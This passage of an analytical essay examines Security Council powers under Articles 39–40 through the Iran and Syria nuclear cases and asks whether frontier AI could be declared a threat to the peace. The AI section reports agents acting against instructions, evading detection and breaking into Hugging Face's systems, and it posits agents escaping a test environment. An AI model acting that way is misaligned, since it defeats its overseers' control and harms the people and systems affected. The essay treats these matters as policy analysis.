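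The estimate also bears on how well such orders work. The US agencies thought Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003 mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure after its secret sites were exposed. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, suggested that Iran stopped because it feared an attack after the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, both of which border it. On either explanation, the most important result was achieved without a binding suspension, long before the Council ordered one.

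The IAEA published its final assessment in December 2015, after examining twelve areas of suspected weapons work. It concluded that Iran had carried out a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003, and some separate activities afterwards. The work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring certain skills. The Agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009, and none that Iran had diverted nuclear material in connection with the suspected weapons work.

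Later findings supported some of the suspicions of 2006 more than others. Inspectors confirmed that two of the workshops named in the missile documents existed and matched their descriptions, but found no sign that Iran had used the instructions for casting uranium into hemispheres. The "green salt" process was flawed and inferior to what Iran already had in its declared programme. But the IAEA concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, though the calculations were incomplete and fragmented. Some weapons-related work may therefore have been under way when the Council voted.

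The military site at Parchin is the best example of a state controlling the evidence. In February 2012 inspectors asked to see a part of the site that they had not visited in 2005. Satellite images suggested that Iran had installed a large cylinder there in 2000, possibly a chamber for explosives tests. In the few years after the request, the images showed demolition, rebuilding and extensive earth-moving there. When the IAEA's Director General entered the main building in September 2015, the cylinder was not inside. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but samples showed no trace of them. The IAEA wrote that Iran's activities at the site had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened there.

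Iran Watch's *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work* criticises the IAEA for mostly repeating evidence it had set out in 2011. The criticism is fair for several of the twelve areas, because the IAEA itself wrote that it had received nothing new on them. After nine years of Council orders, inspectors could say roughly what Iran had done and when it had stopped, but they could not give a complete account. The Council would never have acted if it had waited for one.

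### Syria and the reactor the Council ignored

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The United States said it was a secret nuclear reactor. Syria resisted the IAEA's investigation for years. According to Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment, the Agency's Director General, Yukiya Amano, first evaluated the American intelligence and then found public information that appeared to support it. In May 2011 Amano reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor.

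The IAEA Board found Syria in non-compliance on 9 June 2011 and reported it to the Council. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN* gives the vote as 17 to 6, so fewer than half of the Board's 35 members voted in favour. Several governments questioned the grounds for the report. Russia and China voted against, which made a Council resolution unlikely. The Council took no action.

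The evidence against Syria appeared at least as strong as the evidence against Iran. Inspectors had identified a probable reactor that Syria had never declared and would not explain. Unlike Iran's facilities, however, the building had been in ruins for almost four years, and there was no known activity for the Council to suspend. The Council could still have ordered Syria to let inspectors in and to declare any remaining nuclear material.

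After the fall of President Bashar al-Assad, the new authorities showed inspectors a second site, and in August 2026 the IAEA visited both. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor* reports that the Agency found about 73 tons of natural uranium metal, including 55 tons of fuel rods. Rafael Grossi, the current head of the IAEA, said the reactor had been almost finished and could have produced material for nuclear weapons, according to Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026). The suspicion of 2011 was correct, but confirming it took fifteen years and a change of government. The evidence still did not show what Assad had decided to do with the reactor.

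The Council therefore missed the Syrian case, although Israel had already removed the immediate danger. Israel had acted without the Council's authority and before the IAEA had investigated. This supports letting the Council act on less than full proof, because a government that expects the Council to do nothing may bomb first. The support is limited, since the Council's order to Iran did not end talk of military strikes there.

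The contrast between the two countries also suggests that evidence did not decide the outcome. The National argues that Article 39 is less a legal standard than "a voting outcome" when the five permanent members decide what counts as a threat. Bâli notes that non-nuclear states saw a double standard in the Iranian case, because five of the six governments negotiating with Tehran had nuclear weapons.

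Đipalo, in *The Security Council's Non-Determination of a Threat to the Peace*, argues that the words "shall determine" in Article 39 create a duty, so the Council can break international law by failing to identify a threat. She makes the argument about Iraq in 2014, but it would also apply to Syria's reactor. The argument is hard to reconcile with the veto, which the Charter gives to permanent members without requiring them to justify its use.

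Selective use does not prove that the Council was wrong about Iran, but it limits what a standard of proof can do. Such a standard could protect a state like Iran from an order based on weak suspicion, but it could not have produced an order against Syria, however strong the evidence, as long as Russia or China was prepared to veto it.

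## How confidence is restored and how it is lost again

The veto that kept the Council from acting against Syria can also keep a measure in force after the reason for it has gone. If the Council orders a halt because governments lack confidence in a state, somebody must later decide whether that confidence has returned. In Iran's case, the Council changed its position on who should decide and on what evidence.

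### The exit terms of 2006 and 2015

In paragraph 24 of Resolution 1737 (December 2006), the Council offered to suspend the sanctions for as long as Iran stopped enrichment and reprocessing and the IAEA verified the halt. It would end the sanctions once it determined, and the IAEA Board confirmed, that Iran had fully complied with the Council's resolutions and met the Board's requirements.

Inspectors could verify a halt to enrichment fairly quickly, but full compliance was a matter of judgement, because the IAEA Board wanted answers about a programme that went back twenty years. Ending the sanctions took a Council decision, so a permanent member that still distrusted Iran could keep them in place with a veto. The Council offered only to suspend or end the sanctions, and set no terms for ending the enrichment suspension itself.

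Iran never took up either offer. It got relief on different terms through the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), an agreement with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States. Iran accepted closer inspections and limits on its programme, including a 3.67 per cent cap on enrichment. The Council endorsed the agreement in Resolution 2231. In January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed first steps, and the Council's six earlier resolutions lapsed. Iran was still enriching uranium, which under Resolution 1737 would have ruled out any relief.

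Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025, after which the Council would treat the Iranian nuclear issue as closed. Some restrictions, such as those on missiles, could end sooner if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The IAEA never reached that conclusion, but the restrictions were due to lapse anyway, without anyone having to declare confidence restored.

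Fixed end dates for the restrictions were fairer to Iran, which now knew what it had to do and for how long, but riskier for everyone else, because the restrictions would expire even if inspectors still had unanswered questions. The governments that worried about this got snapback in return.

### Snapback step by step

Snapback is the procedure in Resolution 2231 for bringing the old sanctions back:

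1. A government that takes part in the JCPOA notifies the Council that it believes another participant is in "significant non-performance" of its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
3. Any permanent member can veto that resolution.
4. If the Council adopts nothing, the six earlier resolutions apply again as they did before 2015.

*UN Sanctions on Iran*, a commentary by Sedehi, a doctoral student at Oxford, calls this a "reverse veto". A veto normally protects a state from sanctions, but here it brings them back.

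The United States left the JCPOA in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits about a year later. When the United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, thirteen of the Council's fifteen members rejected the attempt, arguing that it was no longer a participant. France, Germany and Britain were still participants, and they started the snapback process by notifying the Council on 28 August 2025.

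On 19 September the Council rejected a draft from South Korea, its president that month, that would have kept the sanctions lifted. Four members voted in favour, nine voted against, and two abstained. UN News' *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (2025) reports that France opposed the draft on the grounds that Iran had far more enriched uranium than the agreement allowed and had restricted the IAEA's access to key sites. On 26 September a Russian and Chinese draft to allow more time failed by the same margin. The three European governments hold that the old resolutions came back into force on 28 September.

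Russia, China and Iran say that the sanctions did not return. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains that Russia and China think the Europeans had no standing to trigger snapback, so Resolution 2231 expired on schedule in October and the sanctions ended with it. The reasoning, according to Sedehi, is that the Europeans had not completed the JCPOA's own dispute procedure, which goes from a joint commission to foreign ministers, then to an advisory board and back to the commission. They had started it in 2020, but the commission never met. Russia, China and Iran also accuse the Europeans of bad faith and of breaking their own promises to make sanctions relief work.

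The procedural complaint has some substance, because when Iran cited the American withdrawal to justify exceeding its limits, the Europeans themselves answered that it had not exhausted the dispute procedure. But in Resolution 2231 the Council only "encourages" participants to use that procedure, and the 30 days run from the notification. The argument about broken promises is even weaker, because the International Court of Justice has been cautious about claims that a party loses its rights through its own misconduct, and has generally not accepted them.

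### Whether sanctions can return without a fresh finding

Nasri (2025) raised a deeper objection in *Unilateral Snapback Collective Failure*, before the Europeans acted. He argued that Article 39 requires the Council to find a threat to the peace each time it imposes or reimposes sanctions. The Council lifted the sanctions in 2015, he writes, on the understanding that the programme no longer posed the same threat, so a notification from one government cannot replace the Council's judgement that the threat has returned. He also states the opposing view, that the Council authorised the return of the sanctions in advance.

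Snapback seems better read as advance authorisation by the Council. Article 39 requires a finding but does not require the Council to renew it, and the sanctions of 2006 to 2010 stayed in force for years without further votes. Russia and China joined the unanimous vote for Resolution 2231. A government that triggers snapback can only restore measures that the Council itself adopted.

Still, Nasri is right that this is a strange way to judge a threat. A single participant can start the process by notifying the Council of what it "believes", and a permanent member can then veto the only resolution that would stop it. No veto was needed in September 2025, because neither draft came near nine votes. Nine members opposed continued relief, enough to adopt sanctions if Russia and China had not had a veto. Snapback let that majority prevail, as its designers intended.

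Nasri also assumes that the Council made at least an implied finding in the earlier resolutions. If it did not, as some lawyers argue, snapback restored sanctions with the same defect. Yet an express finding would have been easier to justify in 2025 than in 2006, when Iran had just begun enriching uranium on a small scale. By June 2025, according to the IAEA Board, Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons that was producing highly enriched uranium.

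Whatever the law, Russia and China can block much of the UN's work on the sanctions. The committee that oversees the sanctions decides by consensus, so either country can stop it from listing a new company or even agreeing an agenda. On 17 September 2026 both vetoed an American draft to extend UN monitoring of the sanctions. The vote was 11 to 2, with two abstentions (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). Sedehi expects many states not to apply the sanctions at all.

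The dispute also makes it hard for Iran to get relief from sanctions. In the Western view, the terms of Resolution 1737 apply again, so Iran could win relief by suspending enrichment. But to claim it, Iran would have to accept that the resolution is in force.

### The non-compliance finding of June 2025

Before the snapback dispute began, the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance for the first time since 2005. It did so in resolution GOV/2025/38, published as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The resolution passed on 12 June 2025 by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions and two members not voting, according to The Asia Business Daily's *IAEA Adopts Resolution on Iran's Failure to Fulfill Nuclear Inspection Obligations*.

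The case concerned old nuclear work at sites Iran had never declared. Inspectors had found man-made uranium particles there, and since 2019 Iran had not given explanations that they found credible. The IAEA concluded that three sites, including Lavisan-Shian, had been part of an undeclared programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from that programme at another undeclared site, Turquzabad, until 2018, and nobody outside Iran knows where it went.

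In June 2025 the Board reused its 2005 formula almost word for word, finding that the case raised questions "within the competence" of the Security Council, but it gave different grounds. In 2005 it had cited Iran's concealment, among other things, and the resulting absence of confidence. In 2025 it cited only the Director General's "inability" to provide assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful. The new wording shifts the basis for the Council's involvement from governments' confidence towards what inspectors can establish. The reason inspectors cannot provide that assurance therefore matters, and the Board attributed it to Iran's failure to cooperate.

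The Board also stated more clearly than in 2005 how the matter could end. Iran had to explain the particles, say where the material or equipment was, and give inspectors the documents and access they needed. Once the inspectors had verified the answers, the IAEA could report the issues as "no longer outstanding", and the Board would have no reason to pursue them. As in 2005, the Board put off its formal report to the Council.

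### The attacks and the loss of access

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day. The table is based on the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*.

| Date | Event | Effect on inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel attacks nuclear sites; the United States hits three on 22 June | The IAEA stops its work and withdraws all inspectors for safety |
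| 2 July 2025 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation | The IAEA replies that a state cannot suspend safeguards |
| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the IAEA sign an agreement in Cairo | It sets procedures for resuming inspections at all declared sites |
| 20 November 2025 | Iran declares the Cairo agreement over | The agreed procedures lapse |
| February 2026 | The IAEA asks to visit an enrichment plant and a tunnel complex at Isfahan | Iran refuses, citing the attacks |
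| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again, starting a longer war | The IAEA stops its work again |
| 17 June 2026 | Presidents Trump and Pezeshkian sign a memorandum that foresees diluting the enriched uranium under IAEA supervision | Trump declares it over on 8 July |
| September–October 2026 | The IAEA inspects the Bushehr power plant | Iran refuses access to the other sites the IAEA asks to visit |

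Iran ended the Cairo agreement on the day the IAEA Board adopted another resolution against Iran. In that resolution, the Board treated the six Security Council resolutions as back in force and asked for regular reports on them. The vote was 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

An order to stop enriching does less now than it did in 2006, because the main danger is the uranium Iran has already enriched. Before the attacks, Iran had about 441 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent. If enriched further, that would be enough for ten weapons by an IAEA yardstick, according to the Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site but has not been able to check. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three main enrichment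 plants, but Iran has declared a fourth, at Isfahan, which the IAEA has never inspected.

### The report to the Council and what followed

In June 2026 the Board added the missing uranium to its complaint in a resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), which passed by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Council, with Russia, China and Niger against. The report came almost fifteen months after the Board's finding, compared with just over four months in 2005 and 2006.

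The four sponsors, France, Germany, Britain and the United States, said in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that the IAEA Statute obliged the Board to report non-compliance. They said the Board had repeatedly delayed the report to give Iran time, and that Iran had used the time to refuse all access. They accepted that the attacks had affected inspections, but in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) they cited the IAEA's view that no technical or nuclear safety reason now kept inspectors out. They also complained that Iran had not told the Agency exactly where its newest enrichment plant was.

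Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the report lacked a legal basis. Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* reports that in November the three governments made full inspections conditional on an end to the attacks and threats, and on credible assurances that neither will recur. Iran's own position is slightly more flexible. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible", but the Arms Control Association also quotes Pezeshkian as saying that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

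When the Council met on 27 October 2026, Russia and China opposed holding the discussion. They could not veto the agenda because it was a procedural question, and it passed by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, A News reports. IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the Council that inspectors had been ready to return "for many months". Iran's ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, accused the Council of a double standard "in which the aggressor is shielded with impunity", according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*.

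The Council and the Board have heard more statements since then, but news reports up to early December mention no new resolution from either. On 18 November, after addressing the Board, Grossi wrote on X that "gradual, technical steps" could bring inspectors back, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). On 2 December Iran rejected the UN Secretary-General's latest report on Resolution 2231, arguing that he had no mandate to write it because the resolution had expired, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*.

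In 2006 a report from the Board led to a binding order within six months. The 2026 report had little chance of doing the same, because the Council's members no longer agree on whether that order is still in force. At a June meeting, Liberia's delegate complained that the Council had let "competing legal interpretations" displace its collective responsibility (UN Press, *10168th Meeting (PM)*).

### Whether the cause of lost access should matter

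Iran has a good point about how this began. Inspectors were working at its enrichment plants until Israel and the United States bombed them, and the IAEA itself pulled its staff out. The United States then sponsored the resolution that reported Iran for the lack of access. (The three European sponsors say that they took no part in the strikes.)

That does not undermine the finding of June 2025, which came before the bombing and concerned undeclared sites. The Arms Control Association's account wrongly dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to the refusal of access after the strikes. In 2026 the Board recalled its earlier finding and added the complaint about access. Iranian media argue that the IAEA's warnings gave the attackers a pretext. It looks bad that the finding came one day before the attack, but the timing does not show that the Board was wrong about the particles.

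If inspectors have not seen 441 kilograms of highly enriched uranium since June 2025, they cannot say where it is, whoever is to blame. Blame should therefore not affect whether there is confidence about the uranium. Judging a use of force is different. Verfassungsblog argues that the Council could not properly condemn Iran's strikes on its neighbours in March 2026 without assessing the attacks that came before them, because self-defence depends on who attacked first.

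The cause does matter to whether Iran has broken its obligations, and the record is mixed. Nobody could reasonably blame Iran for the weeks when bombs were falling, and a government at war has an obvious reason not to tell anyone where its uranium is. Two days before the October meeting, Trump wondered on television whether to make a deal with Iran or "finish them off". But Grossi told the Council that Iran was also withholding access to sites that nobody had attacked. The inspections at Bushehr show that Iran can let inspectors in when it wants to. Iran also signed an agreement in Cairo for their return, then ended it in response to a vote rather than an attack.

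If access lost through bombing counts fully against the state that was bombed, a hostile government can attack the sites, wait for inspectors to leave and then call for sanctions. But if it doesn't count at all, a state with something to hide has an excuse for as long as anyone threatens it. A sensible rule would hold a state responsible only for the access it could safely have provided. For Iran, that would probably include most undamaged sites. The bombed sites and the stockpile are harder cases, at least while the threats continue.

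The cause of lost confidence matters most when the Council decides what to do. In 2006 Iran held most of the missing answers, so it made sense to direct the order at Iran. In 2026 inspectors need Iran to open its sites and the United States and Israel not to bomb those sites, but the restored terms of Resolution 1737 cover only Iran's part. Iran could stop all enrichment and still get no sanctions relief, because the IAEA must verify the halt and its inspectors may not be able to work safely.

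An order to both sides would fit the problem better, and Article 40 allows the Council to address all "the parties concerned". In March 2026 Russia proposed a text calling on everyone to stop fighting, but it failed to get nine votes and the United States voted against it. The United States could also veto any order that bound it.

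## Whether frontier AI can count as a threat to the peace

The Security Council always had a government to address in the Iran dispute, but private companies build most frontier AI. One of the gravest dangers experts have described to the Council could also arise without anyone intending harm. The Council would have to decide whether Article 39 covers such a danger before it could order a halt.

### Misuse and loss of control

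Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. They can write software, answer questions about chemistry and operate a computer. Developers train a model by processing enormous amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the numbers inside the model until it performs well. Because developers do not write the model's behaviour line by line, they learn what it can do by testing it. Many of the newest systems are agents, which use other software to work through a series of steps towards a goal. A model that counts as frontier AI this year may not count next year, because the term is relative to other models, whereas the threshold for highly enriched uranium is fixed at 20 per cent.

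Misuse means using a model to help with an attack. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, told the Council in September 2025 that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to develop and was already helping people carry out cyberattacks. His remarks appear in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript of the meeting.

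Developers lose control of a model when it acts in ways they did not intend and they cannot correct or stop it. Bengio told the same meeting that nobody knows how to control the most advanced models reliably. He said that if models become more capable than people and there is no scientific guarantee that they are safe, AI "could operate irreversibly outside of anyone's control". He asked governments to plan for this even if the probability is small.

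A year later he told the Council that some agents had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also named a third danger, the concentration of power. That would be a weaker basis for finding a threat to the peace, because companies and governments gain power over others in many lawful ways.

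A government can often reduce misuse by controlling who has access to a finished model. Loss of control is a stronger reason to halt training, because the danger can arise inside the developer's systems before any customer uses the model.

### Whether a threat needs a hostile state

An act of aggression under Article 39 requires a state to commit it, but the article's phrase "any threat to the peace" does not specify who or what causes the threat. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), a study by an independent organisation that follows the Council, describes the Charter as neutral about technology because its main security provisions concern effects, not means. The study also finds that the Council has treated situations without armed force or violence as threats.

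*Aware but Unwired*, published in September 2026 by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, is more doubtful that the Council can use this freedom. It says the Council was set up to deal with identifiable actors and conduct traceable to them, and calls the implications of AI for Article 39 "underdeveloped". Its main concern is AI in conflict, where an attacker can hide. Loss of control creates a different problem, because investigators may know which company's agent caused the harm and still find that nobody intended it.

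### Terrorism, Ebola, COVID-19 and climate change

The Council has dealt with several dangers that had no hostile state behind them. On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it adopted Resolution 1373, reaffirming that any act of international terrorism is a threat to international peace and security. Acting under Chapter VII, it ordered every state to freeze terrorists' money, deny them safe haven and make financing them a crime. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), the resolution created the Council's counter-terrorism machinery.

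Resolution 1373 is a useful model for the misuse of AI, because the Council ordered governments to control private people on their own territory. The Council also acted without defining terrorism, so the lack of an agreed definition of AI need not prevent a finding that AI threatens the peace. But that omission created a problem, because each government could decide for itself whom to call a terrorist.

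In September 2014 the Council determined in Resolution 2177 that a danger nobody intended, the "unprecedented extent" of the Ebola outbreak in Africa, was a threat to international peace and security. The disease had killed more than 2,000 people. Members feared that it would bring unrest to the worst-hit countries, including Liberia and Sierra Leone, which had both had civil wars. The presidents of the affected countries had asked for international help. However, the Council did not cite Chapter VII. It called on other states to send help and lift travel restrictions, but did not order them to.

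When the Council adopted Resolution 2532 on 1 July 2020, COVID-19 had killed about half a million people, and the United States and China had spent months arguing over whether to mention the World Health Organization. The Council described the pandemic only as "likely to endanger" international peace and security, which is the wording of Chapter VI, not Chapter VII. It demanded a ceasefire in the conflicts on its agenda but ordered nothing about the disease.

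The attempt on climate change failed. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution asking the UN Secretary-General to make climate-related security risks part of the UN's work on preventing conflict. The resolution would not have required any country to cut emissions. Twelve members voted in favour, China abstained, India voted against, and Russia vetoed it. India and Russia argued that climate change belonged in other UN forums.

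The Council expressly found that terrorism and Ebola were threats to the peace. In both cases many people had already died, the worst-affected governments wanted the Council to act, and no permanent member had much to lose by agreeing. COVID-19 killed more people than Ebola, but the Council used weaker wording for it, so the death toll did not decide the wording.

These cases show that a threat to the peace requires neither a hostile state nor, since Ebola, hostile intent. They offer less support for a halt. The Council issued binding orders about terrorists, who intend harm, but none about Ebola, which nobody intended. A compulsory halt based on loss of control would be a binding order about an unintended danger, and none of these cases includes one. It would also come before most of the harm. The closest precedent for that is Resolution 1540, on keeping weapons of mass destruction from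 terrorists.

Like Ebola, frontier AI crosses borders without anyone planning it. Politically, it is closer to climate change because powerful countries profit from the activity that creates the risk. The UN has other forums for AI. In 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel, which Bengio now co-chairs, and an annual dialogue on AI governance.

### Meetings on AI without a finding

The Council has held several formal meetings on AI since 2023. The table lists four meetings devoted to AI, along with a broader debate on technology in November 2026.

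| Date | Convened by | Subject | Among the speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | Britain | Opportunities and risks of AI | António Guterres, UN Secretary-General |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | AI in general | Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta; Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | AI in general; the first open debate on it | Bengio; Yejin Choi of Stanford University |
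| 23 September 2026 | France | Safety risks of advanced AI | Bengio; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Clément Delangue of Hugging Face |
| 24 November 2026 | Latvia | Resolving conflicts during rapid technological change | Guterres |

The Security Council's meeting of September 2026 was its first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. The chief executives of two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, briefed the members alongside Bengio. Amodei of Anthropic named misuse and loss of control as the main dangers. He proposed an agreement against using AI to develop biological weapons, shared methods for testing models and verifying commitments, and a system for notifying governments of serious incidents. Altman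 of OpenAI also wanted common standards and incident reporting, and Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI. In press accounts, none of the speakers asked the Council for a determination under Article 39.

Two months later Guterres proposed common baselines for frontier systems, ways to verify risks, and independent oversight. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he singled out three dangers to peace: AI on the battlefield, the spread of falsehoods, and an uncontrolled race between companies and countries. He did not include loss of control over the models themselves. ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026) reports that India's ambassador raised the misuse of AI by terrorists.

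All five meetings took place under the agenda item "Maintenance of international peace and security". The Council also uses this general heading for debates on subjects such as maritime security, although its wording resembles that of Article 39. Putting AI on the agenda commits the Council to nothing, and no permanent member can veto it, whereas one could veto a determination that AI is a threat to the peace. Before the September 2026 meeting, an unnamed European diplomat said that AI losing control in ways that affect international security fell "squarely within the Security Council's mandate", according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*. The diplomat may well be right, but the Council can discuss a danger within its mandate without finding that it is a threat to the peace.

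The Council does not appear to have adopted any resolution or presidential statement devoted to AI. In March 2026 Security Council Report counted only one Council text devoted to technology, an October 2024 presidential statement on scientific developments, which required the agreement of all fifteen members. In it, Council members noted that new technology could bring promise and risks for peace, and undertook to consider scientific advances more systematically. News reports of the September and November 2026 meetings mention no new text. On 11 September 2026 the Council was due to adopt a presidential statement that included language on technology, but its subject was terrorism.

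On 31 December 2025, four Security Council members, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, issued a joint statement on AI and international security. France was the only permanent member to sign. The four promised to follow AI's implications for the Council's work but took no position on how to govern AI. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, attributes the lack of a position to disagreement among governments over whether the Council should have any role.

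### The positions of the five permanent members

The United States has changed its position since 2024. In December 2024 Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, told the Council that misused AI could pose "tremendous threats to the international peace and security" it exists to protect, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He mentioned cyberattacks, repression, and weapons that might malfunction and start a conflict. Under President Trump, the American delegate to the 2025 debate rejected any centralised international control of AI and called fixations on "so-called 'existential risks'" a danger to progress. The United Nations' press record of that debate, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, quotes both remarks.

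In September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. He wanted governments to share best practices and build their own expertise rather than set up "a global regulatory scheme" (*AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, The Indian Express). Even so, Arab News reports that Washington and Beijing had discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The Trump administration therefore seems to accept that such incidents can be dangerous but does not want the UN to regulate the technology.

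China has warned about AI since the Security Council's first meeting on the subject, when it said the technology should not become a "runaway horse", according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. In September 2026 its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and asked governments to give equal weight to development and security. He also said every state has the right to choose its own AI technologies, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports. A government that holds this view could support common safety rules but would have reason to resist a Council order deciding which AI a country may develop.

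Russia doubts that AI as a general subject belongs in the Council. Its deputy ambassador said in September 2026 that people must keep control of AI, but that each state should choose its own controls. In November its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said that the UN Charter and the other foundations of international security remain as relevant as ever, according to TASS's *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes*. A supporter of finding that AI threatens the peace could quote that remark, since Article 39 is part of the Charter, but Nebenzya was not proposing to use the article.

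Britain and France are the most willing to regulate. Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, told the 2025 debate that "super-powerful AI" was about to flood people's lives, and he called for resilience in response. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that a year later Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, said governments could not leave public protection to technology companies. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said developers must not increase AI's capabilities faster than people can understand, assess and control the risks. He wanted states to agree on common rules within the UN. If governments applied Barrot's principle strictly, developers would sometimes have to stop, though the reports do not show him asking the Council to order that.

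### The case for a determination today

A government seeking a finding that frontier AI threatens the peace could start by citing the July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. It could also cite Bengio's statement to the Council that independent experts had confirmed the dangerous behaviour of such agents. It could then argue that the threat already exists, as Article 39 requires, even if the worst harm is still to come.

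The developers' own statements support the argument that frontier AI can count as a threat to the peace. Iran's ambassador always told the Council that his country's programme was peaceful, whereas Amodei told it that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep those systems safe. That standard puts the burden of proof on the builder. In the Iranian case, the hardest question was how far the Council could put that burden on the suspect.

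Bengio went further, saying that the companies admit to catastrophic risks but "offer no convincing technical solutions". He acknowledged that many people suspect the warnings are a marketing stunt, because a dangerous product also sounds powerful. But the companies' motives matter less if outsiders have checked the evidence.

Waiting could also defeat the purpose of a finding. Security Council Report points out that the dangers of a new technology may become clear only once it is widely used, when they are harder to contain. With Ebola, the Council could wait while deaths rose and still help stop the outbreak. If people irreversibly lost control of an AI system, a finding made afterwards would be of little use.

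### The case against

The incidents described to the Council were mostly break-ins to computer systems, not deaths or fighting between states. Governments seldom treat even deliberate cyberattacks as threats under Article 39. They have sent the Council many letters complaining of such attacks, but few mention the article. After a large cyberattack on Georgia in 2019, three Council members blamed Russian military intelligence, which Russia denied. The Council discussed the attack in closed session and took no formal action. If that attack did not lead the Council to find a threat to the peace, an unintended break-in by a company's software is unlikely to.

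Experts also disagree about how serious the danger is. LeCun told the Council in December 2024 that there was "no evidence" that current AI posed an existential risk. He was describing systems that, in his view, could not really reason or plan, so his judgement is weak evidence about the agents of 2026. He also predicted that far more capable systems would stay under human control, a prediction nobody has yet been able to test. Delangue, whose company the agents attacked, warned the Council against fear-based narratives and wanted wider use of open-source AI. He thought the biggest risk was that only some people and countries have powerful AI. A halt would not remove that inequality, and it might protect the companies already in the lead.

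"Frontier AI" is also too broad a subject for a finding. Unlike Ebola, AI has benefits, and Hugging Face used it to defend itself against the agents. The Council would have to name a narrower danger, such as the use of AI to develop biological weapons, or agents that attack systems in other countries without anyone's permission. A finding about biological weapons would be easier to justify because it would extend the Council's existing policy on terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. But it would be a poor basis for a general halt, since governments could respond by restricting access to particular capabilities.

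The text of Article 39 and the Ebola finding show that the Council could call loss of control a threat to the peace. The evidence for doing so today is much weaker than for Ebola, although it is stronger than when LeCun spoke. The lack of agreement among the permanent members is a larger obstacle. The United States has told the Council that it opposes both a pause and global regulation, and either it or Russia could veto a finding.

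The Council's wording on COVID-19 would suit the present evidence better. Members could say that a loss of control over AI is likely to endanger international peace without claiming that it already does. That wording could support recommendations on testing and incident reporting, but it would not be the Article 39 finding the Council needs to impose a compulsory halt.

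## What a Council order to halt frontier AI work would require

A serious accident could change governments' view of the evidence. Suppose that in 2027 agents in training at an American company escape their test environment and shut down hospital networks in three countries. Patients die. The company stops the training and explains what went wrong, but outside experts cannot confirm the explanation. Several governments then propose a resolution under Article 40, modelled on the 2006 order to Iran, with these terms:

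1. All states suspend training runs that use more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs, and stop anyone on their territory from continuing one.
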